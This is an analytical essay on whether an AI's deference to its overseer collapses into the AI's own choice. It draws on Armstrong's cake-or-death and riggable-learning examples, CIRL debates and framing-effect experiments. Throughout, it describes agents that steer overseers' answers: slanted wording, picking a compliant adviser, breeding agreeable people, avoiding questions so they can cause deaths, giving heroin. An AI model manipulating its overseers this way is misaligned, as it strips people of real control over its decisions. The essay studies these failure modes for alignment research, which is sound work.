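# Does an AI's deference to a human collapse into the AI's own judgment?

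## The argument that asking can become choosing the answer

AI safety researchers would like to build AI systems that defer to humans: on certain decisions, the system hands the choice to a person, called its overseer, and acts on the overseer's answer. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, extends the definition to cases in which the system believes it understands better than the overseer what is right, or what people will later prefer. Deference here means acting on the overseer's answer even when the system would have chosen differently.

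Language-model agents, programs that carry out long tasks with tools such as a file system or a browser, already often stop to ask permission. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells builders to require explicit human confirmation before irreversible actions such as sending emails, deleting files or making purchases. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of such agents, describes deciding when to act and when to ask as a core judgment for them.

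All of these designs face the same objection. If the agent can predict how each way of asking will affect the overseer's answer, it may be choosing the answer when it chooses how to ask. The overseer would still say yes or no and the agent would still obey, but the agent would have made the decision.

### What the overseer's answer should add

Designers want human answers for several reasons, and the objection weakens some of them more than others. The most obvious reason is that the person has information the agent lacks. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that need such information for a delegated task, while the person who could supply it is available only occasionally and answers at most one question per period. The agent can keep searching while its question waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026),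 the agent also keeps control of the task when it asks for clarification. It scores each candidate question by its expected information gain, meaning how much the answer should reduce its uncertainty about what the user intends, and asks only if the best score outweighs the disruption of interrupting. A question whose answer the agent already knows has no expected information gain, so the agent has no reason to ask it.

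A second reason is that an agent can need correction on something it has no doubts about. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, considers an AI with a formula for how its goals depend on its programmers. The formula itself may be mistaken in a way the AI's uncertainty does not cover. The programmers therefore need to observe and correct the AI's actual behaviour, and the AI should not extract every update its formula implies and then ignore the programmers. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a formal model of a robot that a human can switch off, the robot's incentive to accept correction comes from its uncertainty about its objective, so an error it does not suspect gives it no such incentive.

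Authority also matters, because some decisions belong to the overseer however well the agent could guess them. *Consent's Been Framed* (Chwang, 2015) argues that an operation typically needs the patient's actual consent, and that outside emergencies it is not enough that she would have consented if asked. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support human agency, uses the philosophical term "sourcehood" for the extent to which a person is the ultimate source of their own actions. Respecting the overseer's authority can cause harm. *ARCHES* describes an AI that manages a city's electrical grid and defers to a single human who decides to shut it down, and people may die as a result. An agent has the strongest motive to influence its overseer's answer when it believes the overseer is about to make that sort of mistake.

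The escalation rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* mixes these reasons. The agent must hand over to a human if its probability of success falls below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. So an agent that is 99.9% sure an irreversible deletion is right still has to ask. Correction and authority would justify that interruption, but information alone hardly would.

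### One deletion, two questions

Suppose an agent looks after a small firm's server. The disk is nearly full, and the agent wants to clear old backups. Because deletion is irreversible, the agent has to ask Dana, the office manager. It can ask, "Shall I free space by clearing out-of-date backups?" or "Shall I permanently delete the only copies of last year's files?" Both questions describe the same files and the same action, and neither contains a false statement. Dana could easily say yes to one and no to the other.

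The questions differ in framing, meaning everything about a question that the asker controls, including its wording, order, timing, what it mentions or leaves out, and who receives it. Engineers make such choices whenever they build an approval prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares systems that pause for approval by, among other things, how granular the approval is, which responses the user can give, and how much information about the action the user sees when deciding.

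Psychologists and philosophers often use "framing effect" more narrowly, for differences in response to descriptions that carry the same information. In the standard medical example, a surgeon can report a 90% chance of survival or a 10% chance of death. Hanna (2011), in *Consent and the Problem of Framing Effects*, worries about such descriptions because a patient may consent under one and refuse under the other. The backup questions differ in information as well as emphasis, since only the second reveals that no other copy exists. An agent could fix that omission by always stating the fact, but it would still have to decide what to put first and what to call the files.

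### The premises

The argument can now be set out in full.

1. The overseer's answer depends on the framing.
2. The agent can predict how it depends on the framing.
3. Every option open to the agent, silence included, is some framing.
4. The agent picks the framing by the outcome it prefers.
5. So the answer expresses the agent's preference.

The conclusion describes collapse, in which the answer depends on the agent's view and no longer on the overseer's own information or values. Armstrong (2015) made an early, related formal argument in *Motivated Value Selection*, pointing out that an agent that learns its values from what it observes is in effect selecting the values it will end up with.

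Premise 1 has a weak and a strong reading, and the argument needs the strong one. On the weak reading, framing affects the answer for some states of the overseer, where her state is everything she knows and values. Nobody would dispute this, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. For example, an office manager who once lost a year of accounts in a clean-up may refuse any request that contains the word "backups", but her refusal still reflects something about her. On the strong reading, for every state the overseer might be in and every answer the agent might want, some framing produces that answer. If the agent also knows her well enough to find the right framing each time, it gets the answer it wants whatever her state, so the answer no longer depends on what she knows or values.

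Premise 3 has a long history outside AI. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* criticises the view that governments should steer people towards better choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise. It reports an argument by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who advocate that view, that framing options is unavoidable, so someone must decide how to do it. (The paper rejects a related claim, that people are irrational if their choices vary between logically equivalent wordings.) Giving the overseer both versions does not obviously solve the problem. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* points out that a doctor who states both the survival rate and the death rate has to state one of them first, and the order has its own influence. Chwang also rejects neutral framing and disclosing all frames as remedies, though he thinks doctors can remove the effect by debiasing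 the patient. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* doubts this, citing a lack of evidence that teaching people about their biases removes those biases.

Staying silent doesn't avoid the problem either. If the agent never mentions the backups, the disk fills up and the files stay, an outcome the agent could foresee and might prefer. Premise 3 therefore looks fairly secure. But some wordings are less slanted than others, even if none is perfectly neutral, and the agent does better to tell Dana when it asks that she is looking at the only copies than to hide it.

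Premise 4 is a separate claim, and premise 3 does not support it. The philosopher Robert Noggle gives the example of a man on a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people, who uses the crush to knock a rival job candidate out of the door. The fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse the shove. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* answers that if the man must bump someone he should do it harmlessly or helpfully, and that a doctor who cannot avoid framing should frame towards what the patient herself wants. That may be sound advice for a doctor who knows what the patient wants, but it transfers badly to an agent that asks because it is unsure. Such an agent can only frame towards its own guess, which the question was meant to check.

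### Prediction, sensitivity and selection

Much of the argument's pull comes from running together three abilities.

An agent may be able to predict the answer to one fixed question. Suppose the backup software always shows the same confirmation box, and the agent is nearly certain that Dana will click "yes". The agent's forecast doesn't change what she reads, so the reply still comes from her.

A more capable agent may also predict how the answer varies with the question. It knows that "out-of-date backups" will get a yes and "only copies" a no. This knowledge would let it steer the answer, but a conscientious asker needs it too. Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, describes an ageing billionaire who wants to look through the family albums before he divides his money among his grandnephews. He will not get through all of them, so his valet can influence the will by choosing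 which photographs lie on top. Armstrong writes that the valet would do much better to select a representative cross-section. To do that, the valet has to know which photographs would sway the billionaire, since otherwise he could bias the selection without noticing.

Finally, an agent may choose its question because the answer varies with the wording. It wants the disk cleared, sees which wording leads to "yes", and sends that wording for that reason. Premise 4 describes only this case, and the conclusion follows only from it. In a comment on Armstrong's essay, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, identified the same fault. If an AI holds a conversation with him in order to get him to value something, and he doesn't know that this is its purpose, he objects however pleasant the conversation is.

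The literature on medical consent is mostly about patients' susceptibility to framing, not about someone choosing a frame with the patient's answer in mind. Hanna argues that a patient's consent is invalid if she tends to reverse her choice when the same options are described in equivalent ways. *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent* replies that this tendency does not invalidate consent by itself. Either way, Dana would have the tendency even if every question came from a printed form, and it does not give anyone else control of her decision unless someone chooses the wording with her answer in mind.

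### Predictable answers and the dependence test

An answer the agent could foresee gives it little or no information, and a reply it already knows has an expected information gain of zero, but the answer can still decide what the agent does. Suppose the agent asks Dana whether to delete some old records. It knows she cares a great deal about them, so it expects her to say no, and she does. Had she cared only about disk space, she would have said yes, and the agent would have predicted that too, because its prediction depends on her values and does not determine them. Her answer settles what happens to the files, and would have settled it differently had her values been different, which is what authority requires. Asking also leaves room for correction, since she will occasionally say something the agent was sure she would not.

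This suggests a dependence test. If deference is working, the answer would change if the overseer's information or values were different, but not if only the agent's view were different. If deference has collapsed into the agent's own judgment, the reverse is true.

To apply the test to the backups, suppose that Dana either has no further use for last year's files or needs them for a tax audit, and that the agent wants either to delete the backups or to keep them. A fixed question might read, "Last year's backups fill half the disk, and no other copies exist. Shall I delete them?" A selecting agent instead sends the "out-of-date" wording when it wants to delete the backups and the "only copies" wording when it wants to keep them. Assume that each wording always gets the answer the agent wants, because Dana takes "out-of-date backups" to be spare copies, and "permanently delete the only copies"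 alarms her even when she has no use for the files.

| The agent wants to | Dana's situation | Result of the fixed question | Result of the selected question |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | no use for the files | clear | clear |
| clear | needs them for the audit | keep | clear |
| keep | no use for the files | clear | keep |
| keep | needs them for the audit | keep | keep |

The result depends only on Dana's situation with the fixed question, and only on the agent with the selected question. But the two methods agree in the first and last rows, so a record of one exchange, with a sensible question and a sensible reply, is not enough to tell which method was used. That requires knowing what would have happened in the other rows.

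The test applies to what happens to the files, not to the overseer's "yes". If an overseer approves whatever appears on the screen, and the agent decides whether to propose clearing or keeping the files, the outcome depends entirely on the agent. Deference then collapses even without skilful wording. The second check varies only the agent's view. If the agent discovers that the backups are corrupted and tells Dana, and she changes her mind, her information has changed too, so the first check covers that case.

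Real cases will often fall between the two columns because the answer depends partly on each party. Three replies to the argument are meant to show that the overseer still helps determine the answer. The bounded influence reply is that premise 1 is false in its strong form, because framing shifts the probability of each answer but cannot fix the answer. The independent information reply is that premise 2 is false, because the overseer knows or values things that the agent can neither predict nor shape. The honest asking reply is that premise 4 is false, because an agent can choose how to ask based on features of the question, such as accuracy and relevance, without regard to the answer it expects.

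## An agent that learns its goal by asking: cake or death, and the child with two parents

The agent that looked after the server already wanted the disk cleared when it wrote to Dana, so it had a motive to choose wording that would get a yes. A designer might try to remove that motive by building a value-learning agent, which is uncertain what its goal should be and treats human answers as settling the question. Armstrong's examples show that such an agent can still have a reason to prefer one answer to another, even before it knows its goal. Some goals are easier to achieve than others, and an agent that scores itself by whatever goal it ends up with will score better with an easy one.

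### One cake or three deaths

The simplest example comes from an early blog post of his, *Cake, or death!*, named after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent gives equal probability to two candidate goals. Under one, it earns 1 point for every cake it gives someone, and under the other, 1 point for every death it causes. It can make one cake or cause three deaths. Before acting, it can ask its programmer, without penalty, which goal is correct, and the answer will settle the question.

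If the agent doesn't ask, it remains evenly split and counts each cake and each death as half a point. One cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths 1.5, so it causes the deaths.

Whether asking beats 1.5 depends on which values the agent uses to judge its later actions. In the version Armstrong calls naive, the agent uses its present values and knows it will obey the answer. Half the time it will hear "cake" and bake one cake, which is worth 0.5 by its present, divided values. The other half it will hear "death" and cause three deaths, which are worth 1.5 by the same values. The average is 1, so the agent doesn't ask. Armstrong later described the general fault, which is that an agent that judges its future actions by its current values will generally resist any change to those values.

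The repair is to score each outcome by the goal that is correct in that outcome. The agent then picks the action *a* that maximises

Σ_w P(w | e, a) × Σ_u P(C(u) | w) × u(w)

Here *w* is a possible world, meaning a complete course of events, *e* is the evidence so far, and *u* is a candidate goal. The score of *w* under *u* is u(w), and C(u) is the claim that *u* is the correct goal. The naive agent used P(C(u) | e, a) where this formula has P(C(u) | w), so its credence (degree of belief) in each goal stayed at 0.5 even in worlds where the programmer had already answered. Under the repaired formula, a cake baked after the answer "cake" scores 1 and three deaths after the answer "death" score 3. The average is 2, which is more than 1.5, so the agent asks and does as it is told.

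Suppose the agent works out in advance that the programmer would say "cake". Asking leads to one cake, worth 1. Not asking leads to three deaths, with an expected worth of 1.5, because the agent's credences stay evenly split until someone actually answers. So it doesn't ask, and it kills three people. Armstrong compares this to plausible deniability. If the agent foresaw "death" instead, asking would be worth 3, and it would give up as much as 1.5 points to have its question answered.

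| What the agent expects to hear | Worth of asking | Worth of not asking | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| either answer, naive formula | 1 | 1.5 | causes three deaths without asking |
| either answer, repaired formula | 2 | 1.5 | asks, then obeys |
| "cake", repaired formula | 1 | 1.5 | causes three deaths without asking |
| "death", repaired formula | 3 | 1.5 | asks, then causes three deaths |

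Once the agent can foresee the answer, it causes three deaths whatever the programmer thinks. If its options were three cakes or one death, it would bake three cakes, again whatever the programmer thought. By the dependence test, its deference has collapsed completely, and the agent caused this just by choosing whether to ask, without any clever wording. An ordinary information-gathering agent would also skip a question whose answer it could foresee, but it would then act on that answer, while the value-learning agent acts as if it had no idea what the programmer would say.

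### A condition on what the agent may expect

The fault, according to *Cake, or death!*, is that the agent's credence in each goal changes when it hears an answer but not when it finds out what the answer would be. Armstrong's remedy is a condition on the way the agent learns: no action, and no failure to act, may predictably shift its credence about its goal. For every action *a* and every candidate goal *u*,

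E[ P(C(u) | a) ] = P(C(u))

where the left side is the credence the agent expects to end up with if it does *a*. Rational beliefs about facts already work like this. A person who thinks rain is 50% likely may read a forecast and move to 90% or to 10%, but if she is sure that the forecast will convince her that rain is 90% likely, she should believe that now. Asking can still change the agent's mind a great deal. An evenly split agent can go to certainty about cakes or certainty about deaths, provided it thinks the two equally likely. But an agent that foresees "cake" must already be certain that cakes are good. It then scores three deaths at 0, and it bakes a cake whether or not it asks.

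This removes the original problem, but Armstrong found a version that it doesn't prevent. The agent can make either three of one product or one of the other. It doesn't yet know which product is the easy one, but it will find out before it has to act. If it learns nothing more about which product is morally right, it will make three of whichever is easy and score 1.5. Suppose a reliable source is ready to tell it that the morally right product is the hard one. After hearing that, it would make one of the right product and score 1, so it prefers not to hear. The agent still satisfies the condition, because cakes and deaths are equally likely to be hard to make, so listening would leave its expected credence in cakes at exactly 0.5.

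Armstrong responded by requiring the same equality given any fact *h*, so that E[ P(C(u) | h, a) ] = P(C(u) | h). Under this stronger rule, an agent that expects to hear "the right one is the hard one" already believes that if cakes are hard then cakes are right, so it gains nothing by avoiding the answer. He admitted that he didn't know how to build such an agent and that the rule might be too strong to be useful.

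### Harry, Gertrude and the seductive question

Armstrong later let the agent choose whom to ask as well as whether to ask. There are 100 copies of Happy Harry, who answers "cake", and one Gory Gertrude, who answers "death", and deaths are again easier to produce than cakes. With the earlier numbers, asking a Harry is worth 1, not asking is worth 1.5 and asking Gertrude is worth 3. The agent therefore asks Gertrude a plain question, she answers sincerely, and it obeys her. A record of that conversation would look faultless, because the agent determined the answer by choosing whom to ask.

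Requiring the agent to ask someone at random would not fully prevent it from influencing the answer, because it also incubates the next generation. Before it asks, it creates 1,000 new people and chooses the mix of Harrys and Gertrudes. If it makes them all Gertrudes, 1,001 of the 1,101 people alive, or about 91%, will say "death". It can also refuse to ask anyone, or delete its own learning process. Armstrong built the story this way to give the agent a great deal of control over the answer and to remove any obvious default.

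In another of his cases, a person answers "cake" to a dull question and "death" to a sufficiently seductive one. An agent that takes any answer as final will ask the seductive question, for the same reason that it seeks out Gertrude. Armstrong argues that a more careful learner can do the same. Suppose the agent treats human values as fixed, tries to infer them from what people say, and assumes that people are rational. No simple goal explains both answers, but a compound one does, in which the person values cakes in worlds where somebody asked the dull question and deaths in worlds where somebody asked the seductive one. This goal fits everything the agent could ever observe about her. If deaths are easier to produce, the agent can ask the seductive question and start killing, believing that it is giving people what they want.

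Telling the agent to disregard its own questions doesn't solve this. A spoken question is also a pattern of vibrations in the air, and the compound goal can refer to those vibrations instead. The agent has to know that people are irrational, recognise this as an example of that irrationality, and have sound principles for deciding how to ask.

The seductive question therefore fails for a different reason from cake or death, which is that the agent's theory of the person is wrong. The agent is confident of the compound goal before it asks and equally confident afterwards, so it has shifted nothing and satisfies Armstrong's condition. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the agent can't fix such an error by watching more closely, because it can't work out what someone wants from what she does without knowing how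 rational she is.

### The child with two parents

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines the problem in general terms and illustrates it with a child choosing between becoming a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent which to aim for. Either parent would give a definite answer, and the child adopts whichever goal the parent names. Rewards come more easily to bankers, so a child with the banker goal scores 10 and a child with the doctor goal scores 1.

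The definition concerns a learning process, which is any rule that takes everything the agent did and observed and returns probabilities for the possible reward functions. A reward function is a rule that scores complete histories of actions and observations. For a complete history *h*, let e(h) be the average of the reward functions, weighted by the probabilities the process gives them. The process is unriggable if the sum

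Σ_h P(h | past, π, ξ) × e(h)

comes out the same for every policy π the agent could follow, at every point in its history. Here "past" is what has happened so far and ξ is what the agent believes about its environment. If the sum depends on the policy, the process is riggable. In words, a learning process is riggable when the agent can change the goal it expects to end up with by changing what it does.

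Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor". If it asks its mother, only one history is possible and the sum is the banker goal. If it asks its father, the sum is the doctor goal. Because the two sums differ, the process is riggable, and the child chooses its career by choosing which parent to ask. The banker goal yields 10 and the doctor goal yields 1, so it asks its mother. Armstrong and colleagues remark that this isn't really a learning process.

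Whether the process is riggable depends on what the child can predict. Suppose the child still believes whichever parent it asks but has no idea what either will say, so all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Asking either parent then gives an even chance of each career, and the process is unriggable. If the parents disagree, the choice of parent still decides the career, but the child can't tell which parent will lead to which career. If the child knows that they agree, the process is also uninfluenceable, meaning that facts outside the child's control fix the result and asking only reveals it. Only the child's beliefs about its parents have changed, so premise 2, that the agent can predict the answers, matters a great deal.

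Riggable processes can also make an agent waste effort that no goal could justify. Suppose that, whichever goal the child ends up with, asking the mother now carries a penalty of 1, perhaps for a long walk to her house.

| The child | Score under the banker goal | Score under the doctor goal |
|---|---|---|
| asks its mother, who says "banker" | 9 | 0 |
| asks its father, who says "doctor" | 10 | 1 |

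Asking the father is better by both the banker goal and the doctor goal, but the child asks its mother because it compares scores from two different scales. It expects to be a banker if it asks its mother, so it scores that option by the banker goal and gets 9. It expects to be a doctor if it asks its father, so it scores that option by the doctor goal and gets 1.

The paper calls this sacrificing reward with certainty, and proves that an optimal agent under an unriggable process never does it. But any riggable process will produce the sacrifice under some relabelling of its reward functions. Simulated agents in a small grid world behaved in related ways. They walked over to a parent to hear an answer they already knew when it suited them, and avoided both parents when it didn't.

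The sacrifice gives designers a reason to object to rigging even if they don't know the right goal. A critic of the original cake-or-death agent has to say that it should have baked the cake, which means trusting the programmer's answer. With the penalty added, a critic can fault the child without any view on careers, because the child gives up a point by both of the standards it was considering.

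### Sartre's pupil and his choice of priest

People choose their advisers too, and the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre thought this meant that advice couldn't make a decision for anyone. In *Existentialism is a Humanism* (1946), he describes a pupil who came to him during the war. The young man's brother had been killed in the German offensive of 1940, and he wanted to go to England and join the Free French. But his mother lived only for him, and leaving might plunge her into despair. He could have asked a priest, but some priests supported the resistance, some collaborated, and some were waiting to see who won, so by picking one he would have decided beforehand what kind of advice he would get. Sartre concludes that "to choose an adviser is nevertheless to commit oneself by that choice." An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine makes the stronger claim that anyone who has decided whose advice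 to seek has already made up his mind.

Sartre's pupil closely resembles the child. Both can predict the advice they would get, and both have several advisers who disagree. They differ in degree, since the child is certain of the advice, while Sartre says only that the pupil would know "more or less" what the priest would say.

The pupil and the child differ more seriously in what happens after the advice. The pupil can listen to the priest and then do the opposite. Sartre's own advice to him was that he was free and must choose, which left the whole decision to him. The child cannot go against its parent's answer, because that answer fixes its goal. The child's choice of adviser therefore has more effect than the pupil's, since nothing that comes later can undo it.

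Sartre also moves quickly from predicting advice to selecting it. A Catholic who always goes to his parish priest may be able to predict exactly what the priest will say without having chosen him for that reason. Sartre would answer that staying with the parish priest, when he knows other priests think differently, is also a choice for which the man is responsible. That seems right about responsibility. But the man's habit doesn't depend on what he wants at the time, whereas the child chooses which parent to ask according to which career is easier.

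The two writers also disagree about whether there was anything to find out. Sartre holds that no general morality could have told his pupil what to do, so the pupil had to invent an answer, and consulting a priest could only disguise that he was inventing it. Designers who build an AI to ask its overseer assume the overseer has values or information that should guide the AI. On that assumption, choosing an adviser for the advice you expect is an avoidable mistake rather than part of the human condition.

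### An answer as verdict, an answer as evidence

In all of these cases except the careful learner with the seductive question, the answer determines which goal is correct. The child should be a banker because its mother said so, and if she had said otherwise, it should have been a doctor. For a different kind of agent, the answer is only evidence about a goal that was correct before anyone spoke, so the agent gains nothing by steering the answer.

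The numbers from cake or death show why. Suppose the programmer favours cakes or deaths with probability one half each, answers a dull question truthfully, and answers "death" to a seductive question regardless of preference. An agent that treats the answer as a verdict expects 3 from the seductive question and 2 from the dull one, so it asks the seductive one. An agent that treats the answer as evidence learns nothing from the seductive question, because it would hear "death" either way. Its credences would stay at one half and its best option would still be worth 1.5. It expects 2 from the dull question, so it asks that one.

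A reader of *Cake, or death!* made a version of this objection in the replies, asking whether an agent that has figured out that the programmer will say "cake" has already learned that it lives in the world where cakes are right. The response was that an agent that doesn't ask is in a third world, where nobody has said anything, rather than in the "cake" or "death" world. The reader then pointed out that the problem seems to go away if a possible world also includes what would happen under each choice the agent could make, such as what the programmer would have said. This works when there is one programmer and one question. With Harry and Gertrude, or parents who disagree, the world contains several answers the agent could have got, and someone still has to say which one counts.

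The same dispute recurred over cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, a model in which a human and an AI share one reward function but only the human knows what it is. Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, argued that a CIRL agent able to predict and manipulate people could force the human to confirm some goal that is easy to maximise. Christiano replied that he "literally cannot construct any Bayesian agent that exhibits this behavior". He reasoned that if the AI recognises that its own action produced the human's words, it won't treat them as evidence of what the human wants, and if it doesn't recognise this, it can't see any advantage in taking the action. He allowed that the behaviour could arise if designers wrote down directly how the AI should update on each answer, without a model of where answers come from, or if they let the human's preferences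 depend on what the AI does. He didn't think anybody would do either.

Another commenter, jessicata, gave the example of an AI that thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin, which would make a dose worth 5, and a 60% chance that she dislikes it, which would make it worth −5. The AI also thinks she will report her preference correctly 80% of the time, whether or not she has had any. A dose then has an expected value of −1 and brings no extra information, so the AI doesn't give her one.

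Armstrong responded by changing what the AI can predict. In the example, the AI wrongly expects a person who has been given heroin to answer much as she would have before. If it instead correctly predicts that she will ask for more, and also assumes that people always act rationally, it will conclude that people like heroin when someone has forced it on them. This is the same problem as the seductive question, except that a drug, rather than the question's wording, changes the answer. It arises without any conflict between the AI's predictions and its theory of values.

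Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pressed the objection in the replies to a later post by Armstrong, *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences*. Shah agreed that rigging would happen if one part of a system estimated human preferences by a fixed rule and a cleverer part chose actions to suit the estimate, since the cleverer part could manipulate the estimate. But in a CIRL game, he argued, a single system does both jobs and the true reward is fixed from the start, so the best policy cannot involve rigging. If such a system had a bad model of people, it would try to learn what they want, reach the wrong answer and act on it. Armstrong replied that the system would not classify giving people heroin as rigging or as a mistake, because it would be following its "bridging law", his name for the assumption that connects what people do with what they want.

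Christiano and Shah seem to be right about rigging in the strict sense. An agent has nothing to gain by steering people if it treats the goal as already fixed and correctly models how its questions affect them. Armstrong is right that this depends heavily on the model of people, and that an agent with a poor model can end up steering them anyway. The harm to the person given heroin is the same in either case, but the cause should matter to designers. They can prevent rigging by making answers count only as evidence about the goal, but preventing the failure caused by a poor model takes a good theory of human error, which Christiano himself doubted anyone could write down.

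Designers also can't always treat a human's answers as mere evidence about the goal. If an overseer wants to correct mistakes that the AI's uncertainty doesn't cover, her answers have to change the goal itself, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process that humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The same difficulty arises when the AI needs someone's permission. Armstrong gives the example of an AI that knows an operation would help a patient but may not operate without her consent. The AI is already certain of the goal, but it needs her "yes" to operate, so even a flawless Bayesian has a reason to try to get it. Armstrong thinks the fundamental problem is to define which ways of convincing her are acceptable and what counts as genuine consent.

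## How far the wording of a question moves people, and whether a machine can predict it

In Armstrong's examples, one question always gets the answer "cake", another always gets the answer "death", and the agent knows which question gets which answer. Armstrong could assume this because the people in his examples are hypothetical. Researchers have been running experiments on whether real people behave this way since at least 1941. Their results bear on the argument's two factual premises, that an overseer's answer depends on the framing and that an agent can predict how.

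### What happens when experimenters change the wording

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 students chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% preferred the certain option. Another 155 students chose between programmes with identical outcomes, described by how many people would die. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 22% preferred the certain option, 50 percentage points fewer than in the first.

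In an older experiment, published in 1941, Rugg changed a single verb. When he asked Americans whether the country should allow speeches against democracy, 62% said no. When he asked others whether it should forbid them, only 46% said yes. Not allowing the speeches should mean the same as forbidding them, so the verb made a difference of 16 points.

Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed in 1974 that a question's wording can also affect the answer to a later question. They showed 150 students a film of a car accident, then asked some of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other and asked others the same question with "hit" instead. A week later, they asked whether the students had seen any broken glass. There was none in the film, but 32% of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 14% of the "hit" group.

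Later researchers repeated some of these experiments with far more people. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, tested 13 psychological effects, including the disease problem and Rugg's question, on 6,344 people in 36 samples. The disease effect appeared again at about half its original size, 0.60 standard deviations instead of 1.13. When two equal groups face a two-way choice, the difference in the share of people choosing an option can't exceed √(χ²/N), where χ² is the published test statistic and N is the number of people. For the disease problem, this limit is √(516.4/6,271), or about 29 percentage points. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, lists four replications of the 1981 paper, all successful. The effect is real, but the first estimate was probably too high.

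The *Correction to Klein et al. (2014)*, published in 2019, fixed a coding error and reduced the reported effect of wording in Rugg's question from 1.96 standard deviations to 0.76. The corrected test statistic allows a swing of at most 23 points, whereas the original effect would have allowed up to 70.

The same project tested other things an asker controls. People reported more hours of television when the answer options covered a higher range. In an earlier study, Americans were more willing to admit communist reporters to the United States if they were first asked whether communist countries should admit American reporters. The project found the same effect of question order when it asked about North Korea instead of communist countries.

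| What the asker changed | Difference in the original experiment | Difference in the large replication |
|---|---|---|
| lives saved or deaths | 50 points | at most 29 points |
| "allow" or "forbid" | 16 points | at most 23 points |
| "smashed" or "hit" | 18 points | not tested |
| range of the answer options | about 21 points | at most 24 points |
| order of two related questions | varies by report | at most 15 points |

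Some manipulations had no effect. Seeing an American flag in photographs did not make people's political answers more conservative, and seeing a faint picture of banknotes behind the questions did not make people more supportive of the existing social system. An agent probably can't sway people's decisions much by decorating an approval screen.

An agent could influence people more by mentioning a number. Klein and colleagues gave people a figure that was clearly too high or too low and then asked them to estimate a quantity, such as the height of Mount Everest or the number of babies born each day in the United States. The effects ranged from 1.17 to 2.42 standard deviations. If the estimates followed a bell curve, an effect of 2.42 would put 99% of the people who saw the high figure above the average estimate of those who saw the low one. So the agent that looks after Dana's server has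 much more room to influence her when it needs an amount from her, such as how much it may spend on extra storage, than when it needs a yes or no.

### How many people the wording leaves unmoved

Even when a change in wording shifts the result by 50 points, many people would choose the same option either way. On the simplest reading of the 1981 figures, 22% of students would have taken the certain option under either description, 28% would have gambled under either, and the other 50% would have changed their choice with the description. By the same reasoning, at least 71% of people in the large replication would have made the same choice under either description.

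This reading assumes that nobody moves against the trend, which the experiments can't confirm. Each student saw only one description, so we don't know how any of them would have answered the other. In the most extreme case, the same percentages would arise if 72% of students moved with the trend, 22% moved against it and only 6% didn't move. That is far-fetched, but some people may well react in the opposite way to most. An agent that knows only the trend would choose the wrong wording for them, so an agent that knew each person well enough to choose the right one would have more influence than the averages suggest.

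The averages could also understate what an agent can do for other reasons. The experimenters compared two wordings, while an agent could consider thousands. Each result also comes from a particular scenario. In *Commentaries and Rejoinder*, a set of responses to Klein and colleagues, Monin and Oppenheimer urge researchers to test several versions of their materials, partly to estimate an effect's size more realistically. An agent could try several versions and keep whichever worked best. Tversky and Kahneman also kept the information the same in both descriptions, which an agent wouldn't have to do.

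There is therefore very good evidence for the weak reading of premise 1, that framing changes some people's answers, but not for the strong reading, that some framing would get any answer from anyone. Rewording a yes-or-no question seems to leave most people's answers unchanged, and these experimenters didn't go on to look for wording that would change them.

### Forecasting an average, a group and one person

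A machine might predict the average effect of a new wording, how a group's answers will divide, or how one known person would respond to the change. These tasks are very different, and the argument requires the agent to do the last one for its own overseer.

Language models are already good at predicting average effects. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 simulate how such samples would respond to each version of the materials, and took the difference between the simulated answers as the predicted effect. The predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, which matched or beat human forecasters. The later journal version, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*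 (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Many of the studies came out after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't simply have remembered their results. But a correlation doesn't show that the predicted sizes were right, since a forecaster who doubled every effect would get the same correlation.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, measured how far AI forecasts were from reported results. She gave newer models the plans that researchers had registered before running their studies and asked them to predict the effects without web search. The main sample contained 1,459 questions from 36 papers. On the most recent 21 papers, half of the forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported result. For a yes-or-no outcome that divides people evenly, that is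 less than 3 percentage points. The errors were small partly because most of the effects were small. Guessing the average effect from the other papers gave a median error of 0.082, so the model was clearly, though not enormously, better than a crude guess.

Vivalt also found that the models' stated ranges contained the result about as often as they should, and were wider for effects that were harder to predict. An agent with this ability would have some idea of when its forecasts were unreliable. But her studies were mostly trials of economic interventions, which are very different from comparisons between two wordings of a permission request. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) also describes research in which models predicted the results of economic field experiments fairly well, but did worse when gender, ethnicity or social norms were involved.

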